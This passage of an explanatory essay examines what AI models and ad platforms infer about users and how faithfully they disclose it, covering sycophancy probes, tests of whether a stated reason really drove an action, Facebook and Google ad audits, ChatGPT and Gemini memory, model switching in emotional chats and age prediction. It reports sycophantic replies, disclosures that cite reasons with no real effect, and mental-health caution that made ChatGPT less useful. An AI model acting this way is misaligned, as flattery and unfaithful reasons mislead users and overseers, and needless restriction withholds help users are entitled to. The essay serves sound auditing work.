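The results also show that such inferences may be coarse. In the three small models studied, "hostile", "sceptical" and "malicious" were almost the same. A dashboard that displayed them separately would suggest a distinction that barely exists in the models.

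In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to score assumptions such as "the user is seeking validation", then trained probes to predict those scores. Strengthening the assumption that a user wanted emotional support made replies more validating, and weakening it made them less so. The researchers caution that the probes may have picked up related features of the language instead. They also found that asking a model to state its assumptions first could make its reply more flattering, so a request for disclosure can change the action.

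Readings of a model's internal activity are also becoming easier to understand. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes research on how its models work, describes a system that turns this activity into ordinary sentences, including statements about a user's gender or occupation. A second network tries to reconstruct the activity from the sentences. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithfulness, so the sentences need the same tests as any other reading.

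### Testing a disclosure

To test whether the inference "seems depressed" led the assistant to offer to decline dinner, someone has to change that inference, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action and the disclosure both change.

| Result of altering the inference | The disclosure changes to match | The disclosure stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The action changes** | The disclosure is faithful about this inference | The inference drove the action without the user's knowledge |
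| **The action stays the same** | The disclosure names an inference that had no effect | The inference played no visible part |

Suppose testers run 200 situations twice, once with the inference that the woman is depressed and once without it. The assistant's action changes in 40 of them. In 34 of those, it offers to decline the invitation only when it has inferred depression, and in the other 6 only when it hasn't. Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test for such pairs, which here gives (34 − 6)² / (34 + 6) = 19.6. Chance alone would produce a value this large far less than once in a thousand tries. Arcuschin and colleagues treat an influence as unmentioned if it is mentioned in less than 30% of cases, so the inference would qualify if the disclosure mentioned low mood in only 5 of the 40 (12.5%).

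The testers should then check the reason the assistant gave. They might reduce the six meetings to two and find that the action changes in only 8 situations, 5 one way and 3 the other. The test would give 0.5, which could easily be chance. The assistant would then have cited the meetings as its reason even though they had no detectable effect on the action.

The hardest step is changing the inference while holding everything else fixed. If the inference is a line in a written user model, testers can delete it and check that the rest is unchanged. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) did this check by having two language models compare clothing shoppers' profiles before and after each edit. They judged that at least 98% of the edits had left the rest of the profile intact. An inference in a model's internal activity is harder to change on its own. When Holmov and colleagues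 tried to change one of Llama's inferences about a user, they succeeded 78% of the time, but each of the other inferences also changed 37% of the time on average. Testers who made a user seem less depressed to the model might also make her seem more trusting. Rewriting her messages to sound cheerful avoids this problem but changes the evidence as well as the inference.

Language models may also give different answers to the same question, so testers need to repeat some situations unchanged. They should compare the assistant's actions with and without a request for disclosure, since the request itself may affect what the assistant does.

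A careful test can still miss an inference if another would have led to the same action. Suppose an assistant declines a dinner invitation for a user, and either the user's six meetings or signs of depression would have been enough reason to decline. Removing only one wouldn't change the decision, so each would seem irrelevant. Testers would have to remove each separately and then both together.

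A designer could avoid some of this testing by giving the part of the assistant that chooses actions only the lines that the user can see. "Seems depressed" could then affect the dinner invitation only if it was on the woman's screen. The assistant would probably make worse suggestions, because it could no longer draw on everything in her messages, and a line such as "six draining meetings" could still imply a judgement about her mood.

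## What deployed products infer and what they show

Outsiders can change what a company's system observes and see how it responds, even though they can't delete a line from its user model. Researchers did this with online advertising years before chatbots had memories. Google and Facebook each had a page that showed users what the company had inferred about them, much like the profile pages of today's assistants. The researchers checked whether the inferences on those pages explained the ads people saw.

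### Google's settings page

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, tested Google's ad settings page with a program called AdFisher. They looked for a clear failure, which they called opacity, where some browsing changes the advertisements a person sees but not the settings page. They couldn't check whether the page was complete, because they didn't know everything Google had inferred.

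AdFisher simulated 1,000 users with empty browsing histories. Half of them, chosen at random, visited the 100 most popular websites about substance abuse while the others waited. All of them then loaded a news site and recorded its advertisements. A machine-learning program identified a simulated user's group from the advertisements alone with 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Advertisements for one rehabilitation centre made up 16% of those shown to the first group and none of those shown to the second. Yet the settings page listed no interests for any of the 500 users who had visited the websites.

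Google may not have inferred anything about drugs. The centre's own website was among the 100, and the centre may have paid to reach people who had visited it. In that case the system acted on an observation. A real user would still want to know, since anyone who saw her screen could draw the inference themselves.

Visiting websites about disability led to advertisements for wheelchairs, and this time the settings did change, though not as the researchers expected. Tests with websites about infertility, mental disorders and adult content were inconclusive. These results don't show that the settings page is transparent, because the method can only prove opacity.

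Simulated users who removed an interest in dating from the page did see fewer dating advertisements. But among simulated users who had browsed job websites, those whose gender was set to male saw advertisements for jobs paying over $200,000 1,852 times, against 318 times for those set to female. Two months later those advertisements had almost disappeared, and the difference was no longer significant. Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google or the advertisers were responsible for the earlier difference. Some of TalkTuner's users also found that an accurate profile can get a person worse treatment.

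### Facebook's explanations

An audit of Facebook came closer to testing faithfulness, because the researchers bought the advertisements themselves and so knew the true reasons for them. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) reported on 35 people who had installed a browser extension that saved each advertisement they saw and Facebook's answer to "Why am I seeing this?" The researchers ran 96 campaigns that each reached at least one of these people.

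In 79 tests, researchers aimed an advertisement at people who had two or three particular attributes. Facebook's explanation never mentioned more than one of them. When the attributes were of the same type, it always mentioned the most common one. For example, the explanation for an advertisement aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) would mention only video games. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding one that nearly everybody meets, such as using Facebook on a phone.

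The explanations could also mislead. In 65 tests the researchers chose no location, but Facebook still told people that the advertiser might want to reach users where they were. Andreou and colleagues don't think this was deliberate. A template seems to have filled in a plausible reason, as a language model might.

Facebook's other page listed what the company had inferred about each user, but left out everything it bought from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. These brokers supplied close to half of the attributes that American advertisers could choose. The page gave a reason for each interest, but 97% of the reasons were vague, such as having liked an unnamed page. Facebook listed an average of 247 attributes per person and added or removed about 11 each day. The page showed no history, so users couldn't see what Facebook had inferred about them on earlier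 days.

Both companies have since changed these pages. Facebook stopped offering brokers' categories to advertisers in 2018, and its parent company, Meta, later added more detail to its explanations, including how the software that selects advertisements uses activity on other websites. Google replaced its settings page in 2022 with My Ad Center, where people can ask for more or less of a topic or brand and limit advertisements on sensitive subjects such as alcohol and weight loss. The two audits examined the older pages. Software now chooses more of the audience without the advertiser naming any attributes, and such a choice is harder to explain accurately in a sentence.

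### What ChatGPT wrote down about its users

ChatGPT can save notes about a user, called memories, and consult them in later conversations. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected memories with the help of the GDPR. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested copies of their data and donated them. The files showed when ChatGPT had saved each memory and which message had led to it. They contained 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 users. The study's main results depend heavily on how the researchers measured them.

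| Result | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT created 96% of entries on its own initiative | The user's message contained no phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory" |
| 28% contained personal data | A language model, GPT-4o, applied the GDPR's definitions |
| 52% contained psychological information | GPT-4o looked for desires, emotions, beliefs and other mental states |
| 84% were grounded in what users had said | The average share of an entry's words that appeared in the user's history, including earlier memories |

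The first figure is probably a little high, because the phrases the paper lists are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages. Still, only 84 entries followed a detected request, so the true share would have to be very different to change the conclusion that ChatGPT usually decides what to save.

The 28% figure is low under a literal reading of the law, since almost any note attached to a person's account is personal data. It is better understood as the share containing obvious identifying details, such as a name or an occupation. GPT-4o also agreed with the researchers' labels only 74% of the time. More troubling, 35% of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks.

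"Psychological information" includes a lot of harmless material. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. About 14% recorded an emotion, which is roughly 7% of all entries. One noted that the user had been lonely at times despite having friends and family. Many of the psychological entries repeat what people had told ChatGPT about themselves, so they are not necessarily inferences.

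An entry can consist of the user's own words and still be wrong, so the last figure doesn't measure accuracy. One person wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." When the comparison used only the message that triggered the entry, the average overlap fell to 47%.

Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from what the user had written. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. So up to 23% went beyond what the user had said. The true share may be lower, because some entries that seemed unsupported came from files the user had uploaded, which GPT-4o couldn't access.

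### What donated data leaves out

These files contain what a real product recorded about its users during ordinary use, unlike the inferences in the Reflective Layer and PRIVA-SEE. But they omit any inference the product didn't save. For example, ChatGPT could guess from a clipped message that a user is tired and answer more briefly without saving the guess, so it would not appear in her data.

The notes are also a poor guide to what ChatGPT infers from moment to moment, because OpenAI designed them to hold lasting facts. An assistant might act on an inference like "exhausted this morning" without saving it. The files also can't show whether a saved entry changed any of ChatGPT's answers.

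Only about 9% of the messages in the affected conversations led to a saved memory. To estimate what the rest might reveal, the researchers trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and applied them to every message. The share of notes with psychological content rose from 52% to between 55% and 59%. This shows what a system could write down, which may differ from what ChatGPT infers without saving.

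The same models can warn a user before she sends a message and suggest a less revealing version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test of 36 messages, the researchers judged that about nine in ten rewordings still got a useful answer. The warning lets the user prevent an inference instead of removing it later from a profile page. But the rewording also hides that she needs help herself, and an assistant with that information might respond with more care.

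### From a list to a summary

The saved notes that the study examined are now an older option. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory changed. The first version, in April 2024, mostly saved things when it had a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. A year later, ChatGPT also began to draw on past conversations through a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a more capable version that combines information from many conversations and updates it over time, for example by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

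Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about them, correct it and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up. The summary is quicker to read than a long list of notes, but less complete. OpenAI warns on its help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that the summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", but doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. Users can switch back to the itemised list where that option is available.

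ChatGPT can also show what it used for a particular answer. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported the launch of this feature in May 2026. A "Sources" label may appear under a reply, linking to the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed to it. Users can mark a source as irrelevant. The feature comes much closer to explaining an action than a profile page does, but most sources show the evidence rather than the conclusions ChatGPT drew from it. A user who opens an old chat about late nights has to work out that ChatGPT concluded she was exhausted. OpenAI acknowledges that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a reply.

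Another option, "Don't mention this again", reduces future references to a piece of information but does not delete the chat or file it came from. This helps someone who is tired of reminders about a divorce. It could also make an assistant harder to understand if, for example, the assistant stopped mentioning a user's exhaustion but kept planning around it.

Google added a similar summary to Gemini in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it was officially available to American adults with a paid plan, but also worked on a free account outside the United States. Users can view, edit and delete its contents. *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) describes these as ranging from career information to interests. Users can also ask Gemini, "What do you know about me?"

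Tom's Guide ran the headline *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you*, whereas Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) refers more cautiously to the "available memory summary". Google also discloses there that Gemini generates "personalised insights" from past chats and may use sensitive information that people have provided. If someone corrects an email or another item in a connected app, Gemini may take days to reflect the change, so a woman who fixed the entry about Tokyo might find her phone silent again the next morning.

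Products differ in how much they tell users before users go looking. In Canada, Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* announced that Gemini would learn from earlier conversations by default. Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* tells users of the business version that Gemini infers their "stylistic preferences and location". Naming the kinds of inference is a small step, but it gives people a better idea of what to look for than a general statement about personalisation.

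Anthropic followed its rivals' approach when it introduced memory for Claude in 2025. Claude writes a summary that users can read and edit, and keeps a separate memory for each project so that what it learns in one need not affect another. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements in most countries. Google says it does not use Gemini chats this way and promises to say so clearly if that changes. An editable summary looks much the same in either case, so users can't tell from it whether the company also uses their profile to choose advertisements.

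### Suggestions nobody asked for

The table compares what Facebook disclosed at the time of the audit with what OpenAI and Google describe in their pages on memory.

| What could be disclosed | Facebook's advertisements, 2018 | ChatGPT, 2026 | Gemini, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That inferring takes place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The evidence | Usually vague | Links to some sources | No links described |
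| The inferred state and its confidence | A partial list, without confidence | A summary, with no confidence described | A summary, with no confidence described |
| Why the evidence pointed to that state | Rarely | Not described | Not described |
| The action that followed | One attribute behind each advertisement | Sources for some personalised replies | Not linked to particular inferences |

Assistants have improved most at letting users edit what has been inferred about them and, in ChatGPT's case, at showing the evidence for it. SpotMe's users asked how it knew they were confused, and assistants still don't explain how they make such inferences.

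Neither OpenAI nor Google promises, in its description of memory, to tell users which inference led to a suggestion they didn't request. OpenAI attaches Sources to replies. In September 2025 it also introduced Pulse, which researched topics overnight based on a user's chats and connected apps and presented the results in the morning, but the help page on memory doesn't mention labels for these suggestions. Google calls Gemini "proactive", and its controls for actions mostly concern permission. Gemini can ask before it acts, and before calling a shop for a user, it confirms what information it will share. That confirmation protects the user from having an inference passed to a stranger, but it doesn't explain why Gemini offered help.

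One of OpenAI's own examples shows that it would not be hard to do better. A user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and ChatGPT begins by listing its assumptions: a few free days after work, an interest in wildlife and photography, a need for strong air conditioning, and dinners that are not too sociable. The user can correct any of these before reading the plan. If ChatGPT opened an unrequested suggestion in the same way, the user would see the inference when it mattered. However, in this example ChatGPT is answering a question, not making an unrequested suggestion, and OpenAI chose the example to advertise the product.

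### Switching models in emotional conversations

An assistant can also act on an inference by changing how it treats the user, without suggesting anything. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. On September 2 the company announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons for longer before it answers, whichever model the user had selected.

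There was a public notice, but not in the conversations themselves. In late September, people who had chosen GPT-4o, a model that many found warm, noticed that some replies had a different tone and worked out that another model was writing them. Many were angry because they had paid to choose a model, and some said that ordinary emotional remarks triggered the switch. On September 27, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained on X that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for single messages on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

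Users who asked could learn what the system had done, but not what it had inferred. It was also unclear whether the system had detected acute distress, which is a state of the user, or an emotional topic, which is a property of the text. A novelist in a good mood can write about grief. People who thought ChatGPT had judged them unstable may have been reacting to a system that had only classified a sentence.

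Such a system will wrongly flag many people, because severe distress is rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Suppose a detector screens 100,000 people, of whom 150 are at risk. If it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so only about 12% of the people it flags will be at risk.

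That may be acceptable, since missing someone could lead to a death and an unwanted change of model usually does little harm. But it is a strong reason not to tell all of those people that they seem suicidal. The message "A model designed for difficult subjects wrote this reply" would be true for everyone, explain the change of tone and avoid labeling anybody.

OpenAI did not offer a way to contest a switch or turn the system off. In early October it began sending the sensitive parts of conversations to a faster model updated to respond better to distress, and it kept the rule that ChatGPT would identify the model when asked. Later that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's caution about mental health had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so users could no longer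 choose the model that the system had been switching them away from. OpenAI still warns on its help page that it continues to make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even if a user turns memory off.

### Predicting users' ages

OpenAI was more open about its other large inference about users. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether a user was under 18, and it began introducing the system in January 2026. It disclosed that the estimate was based on how long the account had existed, the times of day the person was active, patterns of use over time and the person's stated age. Users classified as minors would face extra restrictions, such as limits on graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play. If the system was unsure, it would treat the user as a minor.

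Users could check in their account settings whether the restrictions applied to them. An adult restricted by mistake could prove their age and regain full access by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Users could therefore learn what the system had inferred, how it affected them and how to correct it, but not the specific evidence behind it. Withholding that evidence makes the system harder for teenagers to game.

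Some adults complained that ChatGPT had taken them for teenagers, and others objected to having to show their face or passport to correct a guess they had never asked for. That objection is reasonable, because someone misjudged as a minor has to reveal something more sensitive than anything the system used to judge them, while the woman who was in Tokyo could correct her assistant with a sentence. OpenAI chose to put this burden on adults because it decided that restricting an adult by mistake was better than exposing a child.

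The remedy also corrects only one kind of error. An adult treated as a child has good reason to object, but a 15-year-old treated as an adult will probably say nothing. If OpenAI judged the system by appeals, it would miss almost all the minors treated as adults. To find them, it would need to test the system on people whose ages it already knew.
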